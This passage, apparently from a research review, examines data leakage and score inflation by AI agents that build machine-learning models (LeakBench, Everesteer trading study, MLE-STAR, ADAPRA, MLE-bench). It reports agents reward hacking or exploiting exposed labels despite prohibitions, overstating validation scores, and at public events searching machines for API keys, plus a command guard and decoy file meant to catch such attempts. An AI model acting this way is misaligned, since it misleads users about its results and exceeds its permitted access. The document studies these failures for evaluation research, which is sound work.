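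*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a much larger experiment outside medicine. Agents were given 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs. They complied with the restrictions in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated all of them, but in only 4.7% when the instructions left them out and the scoring still enforced them. Agents completed about the same share of tasks in both conditions, 77.0% with the restrictions stated and 77.5% without, so the completion rate did not reveal the violations. Each condition had 2,880 runs across five models and four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. The researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the restrictions, so agents doing ordinary work would probably comply more than 4.7% of the time.

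Agents could ask about missing rules, but they rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, the share of runs that both finished the task and followed the rules would have risen from zero to only 3.2%. Whoever sets the task, which in LeakBench is the hospital, therefore has to state the prediction time and cannot rely on the agent to ask for it.

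Agents sometimes break rules they have been given. In *Chasing the Public Score*, some runs exploited the exposed labels despite an explicit instruction not to. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a short instruction to avoid reward hacking reduced it for most of eight models, but six still did it sometimes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), five models played puzzles such as Wordle with the solution hidden in a file they could open. Explicitly forbidding hacking lowered its rate in all five but did not end it.

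Those last two prohibitions required the agent to decide what counted as hacking. LeakBench's instruction forbids information from after a specific moment, a rule that may be easier to apply. That could partly explain why DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra had no violations, though LeakBench did not compare specific wording with general wording.

### How the provenance check works

LeakBench's verifier checks whether each column would be available at prediction time, regardless of its name or how much it improves the score. Before the agent starts, the researchers fix the prediction time and label each source column as available or unavailable. At admission, for example, age is available but length of stay is not. The agent then submits a structured record of its decisions, including its features and the source columns used to compute any new ones.

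For an original column, the verifier looks up the label. A computed feature becomes available only when the last of its sources does. With A = 1 for a column that is available at prediction time and A = 0 for one that is not, the rule is

A_derived = min(A_source₁, A_source₂, …).

Suppose an agent combines age (availability 1) and length of stay (availability 0) into a feature called "composite_risk". The feature gets the lower value, 0, and fails. If the agent lists no sources for composite_risk, the verifier also treats the feature as unavailable, so the agent cannot pass by omitting them. A submission fails if it has even one unavailable feature, whatever the submission's score. It also fails if any patient appears in both the training and test data.

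This rule caught a leak in one of the early Claude runs, where the model had included a later column in a set of counts. Bao and colleagues also tested the rule on 90 submissions with known answers, including clean ones, renamed leaks and leaks hidden inside computed features, and the verifier made no mistakes. But the known answers depended on the same availability labels that the verifier uses, so the test shows that the verifier applies its rule correctly, not that the labels are right.

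Even a verifier with only a 20% chance of missing each of three leaking columns, independently, would let at least one through in 49% of submissions that used all three (1 − 0.8³). When the researchers deliberately corrupted the verifier's output, leaks remained only where the corrupted output missed a leaking column. False alarms made the repair program discard valid columns.

The verifier also relies on the agent to declare each feature's sources correctly. If the agent computes composite_risk from length of stay but lists only age as its source, the feature passes. For agents that write code, LeakBench can extract the sources from the feature-building code as it runs and compare them with the declaration. This catches some undeclared sources, but only if the software that records the execution is reliable. A hospital that accepts only a written list of sources doesn't have this protection.

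### Banned names and other defences

A simpler defence is to reject columns with suspicious names. *Reproducible Pediatric ICU Mortality Benchmark on PIC V1.1.0* (Moldovan and Iqbal, 2026), a software package for predicting deaths in children's intensive care, rejects any feature whose name contains a forbidden term such as "LOS" (length of stay), "discharge" or "deathtime". It also requires the same declared time window for every feature, and can optionally check that the underlying events happened within that window.

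The documentation's example of a leak is a column called "los_hours", which comes from the table describing each stay. If the column were renamed "severity_index", it would pass the name check. The optional check would probably miss it too, because that check examines only tables of individual events, such as heart rate readings.

Bao and colleagues tested the effect of renaming columns without changing their values. In one version they called the columns f_01 to f_07, and in another they gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. Forward selection still chose all three leaks in every run, and the provenance check still caught them in 10 of 10 runs. The list of banned names caught them in 10 of 10 runs under their original names, but in 0 of 10 after either kind of renaming.

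Clear names may still help an agent avoid leaks, but the evidence is weak because there were so few usable answers. Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model, leaked in three of five unconstrained runs with the original names. With the changed names, it leaked in all five runs that produced a usable answer, while another five runs produced none.

The researchers compared several defences on the same leaky submissions from forward selection:

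| Defence | Runs with a leak | AUPRC of the final model | Still works after renaming | Still works if a leak is inside a computed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/10 | 0.466 (inflated) | No | No |
| List of banned names | 0/10 | 0.277 | No | No |
| Remove later columns before selection | 0/10 | 0.292 | Yes | Yes |
| Reject any leaky submission | 0/10 | No model | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance check, then drop leaks and refit | 0/10 | 0.277 | Yes | Yes |

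Bao and colleagues favour the provenance check partly because, unlike removing the later columns first, it does not need a list of forbidden columns in advance. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because the check needs an availability label for every source column, and the columns labelled unavailable are the forbidden list. A hospital with reliable labels could withhold those columns from the agent, and withholding them did at least as well as the check in this comparison. The provenance check is more useful when the agent must have access to the full database, or when the hospital receives a finished model that someone else built.

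### A language-model judge and a repair loop

A hospital could also ask a language model to review the submission, and some agent systems have one inspect the code as well. Bao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 to rate 22 submissions without showing it the verifier's decisions, and it agreed with the verifier on leakage in 19 of them (86%). The verifier could be wrong too, so the disagreements are not necessarily the model's mistakes. The model was also small and old, and a current one might do better. Still, a language model with an error rate of this size would be a poor replacement for a rule that takes almost no time to run.

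In the August experiment, the agent submits its decisions, the verifier returns a list of problems, and the agent revises until no problems remain or it runs out of attempts. The list covers leaking features, missing calibration (an adjustment that makes predicted risks match actual death rates), and failure to report results separately for each hospital. None of these rounds uses the final test rows, so the agent cannot use the feedback to tune its model to them.

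A further experiment varied the verifier's feedback to Qwen2.5. Each run started with the same three leaking columns. When the feedback was only a request for another attempt or a notice that the submission had failed, the agent did not fix the submission in any of three runs. When the feedback gave the rule about prediction time without naming a column, the agent removed all the leaks in one round in all three runs. Naming the columns also worked in all three.

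These runs suggest that the agent could correct its mistake once it knew what the mistake was. In the August experiment, by contrast, the agents that received the audit warning already knew the rule. A warning may therefore help an agent that knows the rule but does not apply it. Without knowing the rule, an agent can only guess what to change.

When the agent was told the rule but not which columns broke it, it also discarded some valid columns in two of the three runs. Its average leakage-free AUPRC was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the verifier named the leaking columns. With three runs per arm, this difference is only a rough estimate. But if the verifier has already identified the leaking columns, there is little reason to make the agent find them.

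A fixed program that dropped the flagged columns and refitted the model also removed every leak, so the researchers concluded that the language-model repair loop was unnecessary for this task. They suggest that the loop could help where a fixed rule cannot, for example when an agent describes its plan in ordinary language or when a repair requires a different model structure, but they did not test these cases on current models.

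### When the availability labels are wrong

A provenance check can only be as accurate as its availability labels, and hospital records make these hard to assign. The present-on-admission flag in the multi-hospital data, for example, does not reliably show which diagnoses a model may use, because it marks any disease the patient had on arrival, even if nobody knew about it yet. Ramadan and colleagues point out that under US rules, coders assign this flag after they have assigned the diagnosis codes. If a patient arrives with stomach pain and doctors find a tumour four days later, the tumour was present on admission, but a model making its prediction on the first day could not have used it.

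If the hospitals in LeakBench follow a similar procedure, a model that passes the check may still use diagnoses made only after admission, and its leakage-free score would be too high. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no independent expert has validated how they assigned availability in the two real datasets. They have begun a study in which clinicians and specialists in prediction models will rate the same 22 submissions that Qwen2.5 judged, but have not yet reported results.

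Timestamps can mislead in a similar way. The MIMIC documentation lists two times for each laboratory result: "charttime" is usually when staff took the sample, and "storetime" is when the result became available to the people treating the patient. If a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the result arrives at 11:00, timestamping the result by charttime would let a model use it at 10:00. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using storetime, and asking clinicians and data specialists what each timestamp means.

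The same problem occurs outside hospital records. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer drug trials will be completed. A trial's enrolment looks like part of its original design, so a careful analyst might label it as available from the start, but the registry's current value was entered after the outcome. This column accounted for about three-quarters of a standard model's skill above chance. LeakBench's verifier would accept the false label and pass the model. Registries keep earlier versions of their entries, so an analyst can find such errors by comparing each column's first value with its current one and testing whether the changes predict the outcome.

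Leakage can occur even when a source column is labeled correctly, because the agent's code can still use test rows or readings from after the prediction time. For example, an agent might scale laboratory values over all patients, including those in the test set, or smooth a reading by averaging it with later ones. Bao and colleagues state that their check misses such preprocessing leakage unless the agent declares the result as a computed feature.

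## Trading models whose validation days overlapped with training days

Labelling each column as available or unavailable also doesn't prevent leaks from how an agent splits rows into training and validation sets. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents a table in which every feature was known on its date. In about a quarter of the runs that reported a validation score, the agent still greatly overstated its model's performance, mostly because of a leak through the split.

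The agents had to predict returns on futures, which are contracts to trade something at an agreed price on a later date. The three researchers work for Everesteer, a company in Budapest, and they build and operate the platform that supplied the data. Everesteer scores models on hidden data, so it has some interest in showing that agents' own scores are unreliable.

### Ten prompts and four models

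The training table has one row per instrument per day, with 178 features and 15 targets. The researchers hid the dates and the names of the instruments, because a language model may remember how a market moved in a particular year. The main target is an instrument's return over 20 days, adjusted for volatility and ranked against the other instruments on the same day.

Each run was a new Claude Code session with no internet access and about 40 minutes to train a model and save its predictions. The ten prompts left more and more to the agent:

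| Prompt | What the agent should build | Instruction on validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sum of chosen features, each with equal weight and a plus or minus sign | None |
| 2 | Ridge regression | Blocks of consecutive days, with a gap |
| 3 | LightGBM, trained on ranks | None |
| 4 | Any gradient-boosted trees | None |
| 5 | Any single model | Agent's choice |
| 6 | Any single model, trained on any of the targets | Agent's choice |
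| 7 | Up to five models, combined | Agent's choice |
| 8 | Anything | None |
| 9 | "A model for this tournament" | None |
| 10 | "A model which scores high" | None |

Ridge regression is a linear model that keeps its weights small. LightGBM is a program for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. Of the 200 runs, 184 produced usable predictions. Nearly all the failures were Haiku runs that wrote the wrong row identifiers.

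The final score came from four later periods of about a year each, whose labels no agent saw. It is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes across the instruments on each day, averaged over the four periods. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Prediction is hard here, and the median score for most combinations of prompt and model was between 0.10 and 0.14. The score an agent claimed is the same correlation, which the agent measured on rows it held out from the training table.

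### Nineteen shared returns

The label for day t uses the returns of days t + 2 to t + 21. The label for day t + 1 uses those of days t + 3 to t + 22, so the two labels share 19 of their 20 returns. If daily returns are independent, labels d days apart have a correlation of

(20 − d)/20

for d up to 20, by a formula in Li's *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026). That gives 0.95 for neighbouring days, 0.5 for days ten apart and 0 for days twenty apart. The volatility adjustment and the ranking will change these numbers somewhat in the Everesteer data, but the overlap remains.

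Suppose an agent holds out a random fifth of the days. For about 4% of the held-out days (0.2 × 0.2), the days on both sides are also held out. The other 96% have at least one neighbouring day in the training data, with nearly the same label. The features are nearly the same too, since an average over the past 60 days, for example, changes little overnight. A flexible model can match a held-out day to its neighbour by these features and repeat the neighbour's label. As López de Prado explained in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (2017), this can raise the validation score even if the features have nothing to do with future returns.

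Li demonstrated the effect on 3,000 days of random returns. Each day's label was the sum of the next 20 returns, and its features were four moving averages of past returns, so no model could predict the labels. Li used a model that copies the label of the most similar training day. The correlation between its predictions and the labels was 0.318 when days were assigned to five folds at random, and 0.004 when each fold was a block of consecutive days.

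### Purging and the embargo

López de Prado's remedy has two steps. The first, purging, deletes every training row whose label overlaps in time with a held-out label. Suppose an agent holds out days 501 to 600, whose labels use the returns of days 503 to 621. The first day whose label overlaps that range is day 482, whose label ends with the return of day 503, and the last is day 619, whose label begins with the return of day 621. Purging therefore deletes days 482 to 500 and days 601 to 619 from the training data.

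An embargo deletes more rows after the held-out block. Day 620 shares no returns with the held-out labels, but its features may still resemble those of day 600, because many financial series change slowly. López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the time steps, or 30 days in a table of 3,000. The days before the block need no embargo, because a trader on day 501 could have used any label that was complete before that day.

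In Li's simulation, keeping the days in blocks removed nearly all of the leak, and purging then lowered the correlation only from 0.004 to 0.000. Each block had 600 days, and only the 19 days at each end, about 6% of the block, had labels that overlapped with training labels. With blocks of 60 days, the share would be 63%, and purging would matter much more.

Bencsik and colleagues separated their own periods in the same way, leaving out 41 trading days between the training table and a practice year, and another 88 between the practice year and the first scored period. Each label is complete 21 trading days after its row, so no training label overlaps the returns used for scoring.

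### What the agents claimed and what they scored

Of the 184 usable runs, 162 included a validation score, and in 39 of those the reported score was more than 0.2 above the actual score. For a model with an actual score of 0.11, that means a reported score above 0.31, almost three times the actual one.

Most of these overclaims came from random splits. Of the 28 runs that held out random days, 26 overclaimed by more than 0.2. In the 115 runs that validated on days in time order, the median claim was 0.009 below the score. Of these, 59 tuned their models on the same rows they used for validation, but none of the 59 overclaimed by more than 0.037. These figures exclude three Haiku runs in the time-ordered group, whose descriptions did not explain their claims.

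The remaining 19 runs are in neither group and must include at least ten of the overclaims, so random days don't fully explain the overclaiming. Bencsik and colleagues also had to rely on the agents' own accounts of how they validated, and they chose all their analyses after seeing the results.

| Model | Runs that reported a claim | Median claim minus score | Claims more than 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
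| Fable 5.1 | 45 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 45 | −0.004 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 42 | +0.014 | 18 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | +0.243 | 16 |

Eighteen of Sonnet's 42 claims were far too high, which its median does not show. On prompts 3 to 9, Sonnet held out random days for validation in 18 of 35 runs, compared with five for Opus and none for Fable. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak and kept neighbouring days together when they split the data. The prompts did not mention that the target spans 20 days, so the agents had to work this out from the data. Fable's avoidance of random splits may be related to its effort, as an average Fable run cost about 15 times as much as a Sonnet run.

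The leak may also have led some agents to build worse models, because a random split rewards memorising individual days, but the evidence for this is weak. On prompt 3, Sonnet's median claim was 0.400 too high and its median score was 0.056, while Haiku's median claim was 0.448 too high and its median score was 0.061. Opus and Fable made accurate claims and scored 0.115 and 0.107. But Sonnet also held out random days in at least 13 of its 30 runs on prompts 4 to 9, and on prompts 4 to 7 its median scores were only slightly below those of Opus and Fable.

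One Haiku run had a different problem, feature leakage. It used other targets as features, although these columns were blank in the data for the scored periods. Its reported correlation was 0.87, but it scored 0.017, the lowest of any Haiku run.

A claim can also be wrong because the market changed. In the practice year, 96% of the usable runs scored below zero, although 98% scored above zero in all four later periods. The median Opus score for the practice year was −0.053. If the later periods had resembled that year, an honest claim of 0.12 would have been about 0.17 too high. The time-ordered claims were therefore accurate partly because the later years happened to resemble the training data.

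The practice year also misled agents in a separate experiment where they staked virtual money on their models. Eight agents reversed their predictions because of it, five of them even though they had a positive result on their own held-out data. Agents lost 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions.

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared claims with results in a less controlled setting. Four coding agents collected market data from the web and built their own backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. In 63 of 120 sessions, the agents passed a check that every simulated trade came after its signal. A session with nothing to check also fails, so the other 57 did not necessarily use future data.

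The delivered trades did not reproduce the reported returns in any of the 120 sessions. Only five sessions supplied enough material to rebuild even part of the returns, and the rebuilt figures did not match the reported ones. The other 115 show poor record-keeping, and their reported returns could be right or wrong.

### The prompt that prescribed the split

Prompt 2 told agents to validate on blocks of consecutive days and to leave a gap between the training and validation days. No claim in its 20 runs exceeded the score by more than 0.049. Compared with the overclaims on prompt 3, this one-sentence instruction seems to have helped a lot, much as stating a prediction time did in LeakBench.

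But prompt 2 also prescribed ridge regression, which can't easily memorise individual rows. The same is true of logistic regression, which gained little from duplicated rows in Sharma's benchmark. The claims might therefore have been accurate even with a random split, so the study can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the model.

The other prompts provide some indirect evidence. Prompts 1 and 2 had 40 runs between them, so at least 75 of the 115 time-ordered runs came from later prompts, where agents mostly built boosted trees. Nearly all the claims from those runs were accurate too. A good split is therefore enough to keep claims accurate even for flexible models, and the instruction would probably help any agent that followed it. It is unknown how often Sonnet and Haiku would follow it when building trees. Adding the instruction to prompt 3 and running it 20 times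 would have answered this for about $7, at the study's average cost per run.

Telling an agent to check more carefully may help less than giving it a specific data split. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested agents on engineering tasks such as turning drawings into computer models of solid objects. The agents' own estimates during a run overstated their hidden scores by 25 points. Telling them to do more validation changed the hidden scores by −0.1 points (interval −1.8 to 1.7). Their checks resembled the examples they already had, so they learned little from more checks of the same kind. However, the experiment measured whether the work improved, and an agent could also learn to describe work of the same quality more accurately.

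Even a specific instruction works only if the agent follows it. Gencay (2026) argues in *What survives honest evaluation?* that telling a language model to avoid future data is weak protection if its software environment still exposes that data. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to variability) of 35 and passed every statistical test for overfitting. Those tests correct for strategies that do well by luck among many attempts, but this one did well because it used future prices.

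Another option is to have a separate program score the models on labels hidden from the agents, as in *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of agents that build machine-learning models. On 30 public competitions, the system reached an average percentile rank of 76.0 after 72 hours with this separate scoring and 56.3 without it. But *AIRA_2* chooses its hidden rows at random. On the Everesteer data, that would put near-copies of the hidden labels in the training table, which would inflate the scores even though no agent could see the hidden labels or report a score of its own.

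### The guard and the decoy file

Bencsik and colleagues also prepared for agents that might search for the answers. The prompts told agents to use only the files in the data folder, and a guard blocked commands that reached outside the workspace. The guard only matches text in the agent's commands, so an agent might get past it by writing a command in an unexpected way. As a second check, the researchers left a decoy file of fake targets where an agent searching the machine would find it. Predictions copied from the file would closely match the fake targets, but no run's predictions matched them better than chance.

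This is good evidence that no agent copied the file, but weaker evidence that none tried, because the guard would have stopped obvious attempts before they reached the decoy. It also doesn't show what these agents would do if they could easily reach real labels. The agents in Chen and colleagues' first experiment always exploited such labels.

Agents also behaved less carefully at Everesteer's public events, where participants wrote their own prompts. Some searched the machine for API keys (the passwords programs use to access online services) and guessed a missing character in a truncated key. But others refused to copy competitors' models.

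The decoy test could not have detected the overlapping labels, because an agent that splits days at random between training and validation uses only the files it was given. All 39 runs with inflated claims passed the test.

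## MLE-STAR: a language model that checks the agent's code for leakage

The decoy file could not reveal a random split of overlapping days, but the split is visible in the agent's code. A reviewer who reads the script before it runs could therefore stop such a leak before it produces a score. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google agent that uses a language model for this review.

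MLE-STAR takes a task description and data files and writes a complete machine-learning program. It first searches the web for suitable models and builds an initial script from the best of them. It then alters or switches off parts of the script to find which part most affects the validation score. It rewrites that part in several ways and keeps a rewrite if it scores at least as well as the best version so far.

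The researchers tested MLE-STAR on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, using a smaller version of the benchmark MLE-bench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR reached medal level in 64% of 66 runs. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, its rate was 44%, and AIDE's was 26%. AIDE is an earlier agent that keeps a tree of candidate scripts and refines one at a time. A summary on Google's research blog, also titled *MLE-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025), compares the 64% with AIDE's 26%, but those two figures come from different language models. None of these results measures the effect of the leakage checker alone.

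### How the checker works

Yoon and Nam explain that they added the checker because generated scripts sometimes used the test data while preparing the training data. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the whole script and copies out, word for word, the block that preprocesses the validation and test rows.
2. In the same answer, it states whether there is leakage. The prompt lists what to verify: that the script trains on training rows only, that it has not trained on the validation rows before it prints the validation score, and that preprocessing lets no information from validation or test rows into training.
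3. If the answer is yes, a second prompt tells the model that validation and test rows are influencing training, and instructs it to rewrite the code so that they no longer do.
4. MLE-STAR puts the new block in place of the old one and runs the script.

The check has to come before the run because MLE-STAR chooses between scripts by their validation scores. If a leaky script were scored before it was checked, it could beat a better script and become the starting point for later rewrites.

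### A median computed from two tables

Nam and colleagues illustrate the checker with Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle practice competition. The task is to predict, from columns such as age and spending on room service, which passengers of a fictional spaceship ended up in another dimension. The label column is called "Transported".

The leaky script joins the training and test tables, computes the median of each numerical column over both, and fills in missing values with it. Suppose the known ages are 20, 30 and 40 in the training table and 50 and 60 in the test table. The median of all five is 40, so a missing age in the training table becomes 40. The median of the training ages alone is 30, so the test data has changed a value the model trains on.

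The checker's rewrite computes the medians from the training rows, stores them, and uses them to fill gaps in the test rows. In the example, a missing age becomes 30 in both tables. This is the learn-predict separation that Kaufman and colleagues recommended.

The correction is right, but it probably made little difference to the score, because this kind of leak barely changed the scores in Sharma's benchmark.

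The example may show an agent breaking an instruction. The script loads the test data, which the prompts for MLE-STAR's first scripts already forbid. But MLE-STAR has to load the test data in its last stage to make the final predictions, and the paper does not state in which stage the model wrote this script.

### One measured failure, without a matching run

The paper's only measurement of leakage comes from the same competition. With the checker switched off, MLE-STAR's changes to the script raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8%, while test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The language model had built features from the label, "Transported", so the final model relied on a column that the test table doesn't have.

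A search guided by the validation score would have kept those changes. Validation accuracy was 1.6 points above test accuracy before the changes and 13.3 points above it afterwards. Unlike the leak in Sharma's target-encoding runs, this one reached the validation rows but not the test rows, so the test score revealed it.

This example shows why an agent needs some protection against leakage, but not how well the checker provides it. Nam and colleagues don't report a matching pair of scores with the checker on, how many scripts it flagged, how often it was right, or how many leaks it missed. In a separate comparison on this competition, the full system averaged 80.9% test accuracy over five runs, close to the accuracy before the leak. Its accuracy evidently did not collapse in the same way, but those runs could have avoided the leak for reasons other than the checker. The example is also not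 from the 22 competitions used to calculate the medal rates.

The checker's questions may not cover this leak. Suppose the script copies each passenger's own label into a new feature. The model trains only on training rows, whose features depend only on training labels. No validation data reaches training, so the script satisfies every condition in the prompt, read literally. The validation score is still worthless, because each validation row's features include its label. A good language model would probably flag the script anyway, since the prompt mentions data leakage by name and the error is glaring. If the script instead averaged the label over groups of passengers from the whole table, validation labels would reach the training features, and the prompt would cover the error directly. The paper does not specify which kind of feature the model built.

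### What the two prompts leave out

Neither prompt mentions columns whose values nobody could know at prediction time. Suppose MLE-STAR's script for the bank splits the loans first, fits every transformation on the training rows, and trains on all the columns, including collection calls. The correct answer to the checker's questions would still be that there is no leakage.

Even if the checker considered whether a column would be available at prediction time, it would have little information to judge by. Its prompt contains the script but not the task description, the meaning of the columns, or the moment of prediction. In LeakBench, by contrast, the researchers had to determine which columns were available before the provenance check could work.

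Another part of MLE-STAR could make this problem worse. Before refinement starts, a "data usage checker" reads the task description and the initial script, and adds any supplied information the script doesn't use. In one materials competition, this lowered the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559, because the first script hadn't used a set of files describing the crystals' geometry. At the bank, the same instruction would make the agent more likely to add the data on collection calls.

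This gap matters less on Kaggle than at a company, such as a bank, that exports its own database and has no organiser to remove columns that would give away the answer. Competition organisers usually remove those columns and supply a test table with the same input columns as the training table, so an agent can treat nearly every column in the test table as legitimate.

The prompts also don't tell the model to check how the script chose its validation rows. The random splits in the Everesteer experiment could pass the check, because a script that holds out random days can still train only on training rows. To find that leak, a reviewer would have to ask what each label measures and over which dates.

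The prompts also don't address selection bias. With the paper's settings, a run tries 16 rewrites for each of two parallel solutions, then five ways of combining them, and judges them all by validation score. The winner's score will be somewhat too high even if every script is free of leakage. This does not inflate the medal rates, which depend on separate test labels, but a user without such labels would see only the inflated score.

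A long script may cause leakage in two blocks, such as one that computes label averages and another that fills missing values. The model reads the whole script in the first step, so it could detect both problems, but it can return only one block for repair. Neither prompt includes a test of whether the repair worked.

MLE-STAR's language model handled leakage unreliably in some of its plans for combining solutions. One plan is to preprocess the training and validation sets separately "to avoid data leakage". Taken literally, that means scaling the validation rows by their own statistics, which is the wrong remedy. A few lines later, the same plan correctly applies the preprocessing learned from the training rows. Another plan has two models predict every row of the training file, then trains a third model on those predictions to combine them. The first two models were already trained on those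 rows, so the third would learn to give more weight to whichever had memorised more. If the validation rows come from the same file, their labels would influence the combination too.

### Leaks in code from AIDE and CatDB

Joining the training and test tables seems to be common in agents' code. Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) compared existing agents with *SEMPIPES*, their tool in which programmers describe data operations in plain language and a language model writes the code. They often saw agents' scripts that joined the two tables and then scaled or imputed them together.

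Most benchmarks do not publish the code that their agents wrote, so the researchers used the only public collection they could find. It comes from CatDB (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2025), a system that summarises a dataset's columns and turns the summary into detailed instructions for a language model. The collection holds scripts from CatDB and from AIDE, which the CatDB team had run for comparison.

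Ovcharenko and colleagues concluded that both systems tend to reproduce the error. They point to the line where it occurs in three scripts from each system, including an AIDE script for a bike-sharing dataset and a CatDB script for a dataset of house sales. They call their inspection superficial and not exhaustive, and we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many scripts they inspected. Boehm worked on both this paper and the CatDB paper, so the finding against CatDB at least does not come from a rival group.

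They attribute this to language models copying the pattern from Kaggle code. A Kaggle competitor receives all the test rows in advance, without labels, and needs to predict only those rows. Using them to compute a median can be sensible there, even though it makes the score a poor guide to later data. The bank cannot do the same with next year's applicants, because it has to decide on each loan as the application arrives.

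CatDB can also write code without leakage. In the example that Fathollahzadeh and colleagues print, a pipeline for predicting salaries learns its imputation and encoding from the training rows alone. The instructions name the training and test files separately and call for two columns to be imputed, but they don't specify which rows to learn the imputation from, so the model chose correctly here without being told. CatDB automatically checks its scripts only for syntax errors and crashes, so it would miss a script that joins the training and test tables but runs without error.

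### How well older models spotted such errors

A language model that learned to write leaky code from public examples may also accept such code when reviewing it. A comment in the leaky Spaceship Titanic script presents the joined table as a way to get "Consistent Preprocessing", which could make such a model more likely to accept the code.

*Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models of the time could review students' machine-learning code. The researchers prepared one script for each of 20 common errors, including scaling, imputing or selecting features before splitting the data, and splitting a dataset at random when it has several samples per person. Google's Gemini wrote the scripts, usually without being asked for a mistake. The researchers kept scripts that contained the error they wanted, and sometimes inserted the error themselves.

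All four models, one commercial and three open, found fewer than half of the errors. They caught the most basic errors but did particularly badly on the early stages of a pipeline, where many leaks occur. The commercial model and the much smaller open ones performed fairly similarly.

These results are old, and current models would probably do much better. Because the study used only one script per error, its results also don't show whether models find a type of error hard or the particular script was confusing. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which MLE-STAR used in most of its experiments, dates from roughly the same period as the models in the study. MLE-STAR's checker may therefore have missed many leaks, and the two examples in the MLE-STAR paper cannot rule that out.

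### AdaPRA: a reviewer that runs its own checks

Even a capable reviewer can't catch every error by reading code, because some errors appear only in the files a script produces. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewer a terminal so it can test the agent's work. The agent, an open model called Qwen3-Coder-Next, makes five attempts at each Kaggle competition and keeps its files between attempts. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the work every 10 or 20 turns and again when the agent tries to finish. The reviewer can read the agent's files but not change them, and it writes and runs its checks in its own folder.

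The reviewer starts with 19 criteria. The researchers derived 17 of them by comparing strong and weak past attempts, and added two that apply across attempts. For each criterion, the reviewer estimates the probability that the agent has met it and how important the criterion is at that stage. The agent receives only the criteria with an importance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6, together with suggested fixes. Neither model receives Kaggle scores or test labels.

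In one competition, the agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and no error message appeared. The reviewer found that every clip had the same predicted probabilities and traced the problem to the path.

The reviewer can also add criteria for a particular task. In a competition to predict a magnetic interaction between atoms, it added a rule against feature leakage that prohibited using components of the target as features. MLE-STAR's prompts contain nothing comparable.

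To isolate the value of running code, Naik and colleagues took away the reviewer's terminal and let it only read. They measured the agent's average position on the Kaggle leaderboards as a percentile, counting the best of its five attempts:

| Condition | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a reviewer | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Reviewer that only reads | 63.0 | 31.8 |
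| Reviewer that reads and runs code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

Letting the reviewer run code improved the best of five attempts by 6.0 points on the easier competitions (p = 0.012) and 4.3 points on the harder ones, where the difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.077). The best of five is a generous measure, because a user without test scores would not know which attempt to choose. The average attempt on the easier competitions gained only 3.2 points.

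A reviewer that can run code can still make the agent perform worse. With DataPRM, a much smaller model that also runs code but grades each step separately, the agent's percentile fell to 54.6 on the easier competitions and 23.1 on the harder ones, below its results with no reviewer. Claude, the better reviewer, was expensive, accounting for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder competitions.

These percentiles reflect every kind of advice the reviewer gave, from fixing file paths to trying stronger models, so they do not show how many leaks it prevented. The closest measure is how often the reviewer flagged invalid cross-validation. In runs with the original 19 criteria, it did so at least once in 32% of attempts on the easier competitions and 57% on the harder ones. These flags are the reviewer's own judgements and may include faults other than leakage.

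Whether running code helps against leakage also depends on which check the reviewer runs. Recomputing a cross-validation score from the agent's saved predictions, one of the researchers' examples, would catch an agent that misreported its score. But if the pipeline leaked, the saved predictions already reflect the leak, and the recomputed score will be just as inflated. The check in *TabDAG*, which changes a row's label and reruns the feature code, would be more useful if the reviewer applied it to validation rows. It would have exposed features that copied "Transported", but not the bank's collection calls, which stay the same when someone edits the default column.

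## MLE-bench: rules and log checks in a benchmark built from public competitions

ADAPRA's reviewer never received test labels, so the researchers could use those labels to measure how well the agent's models worked. Such a measurement is fair only if the agent can't get the labels some other way, which is hard to ensure when the data come from a public competition. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI turned 75 Kaggle competitions into a benchmark that Google later used to score MLE-STAR. They gave agents written rules, ran two automatic checks for cheating, and tested whether a language model's memory of the competitions inflated its scores.

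### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions. They left out those run by community members, which Kaggle vets less closely, and 586 remained. They screened these by hand and kept 75 that they could grade on their own machines. Each task consists of the original description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the human leaderboard. In the experiments, an agent had up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It won a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants.

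Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. When it does, the researchers made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. For example, the competition to identify dog breeds has 10,222 labelled training photographs. About 1,000 of them become the new test set, and the agent trains on the other 9,200.

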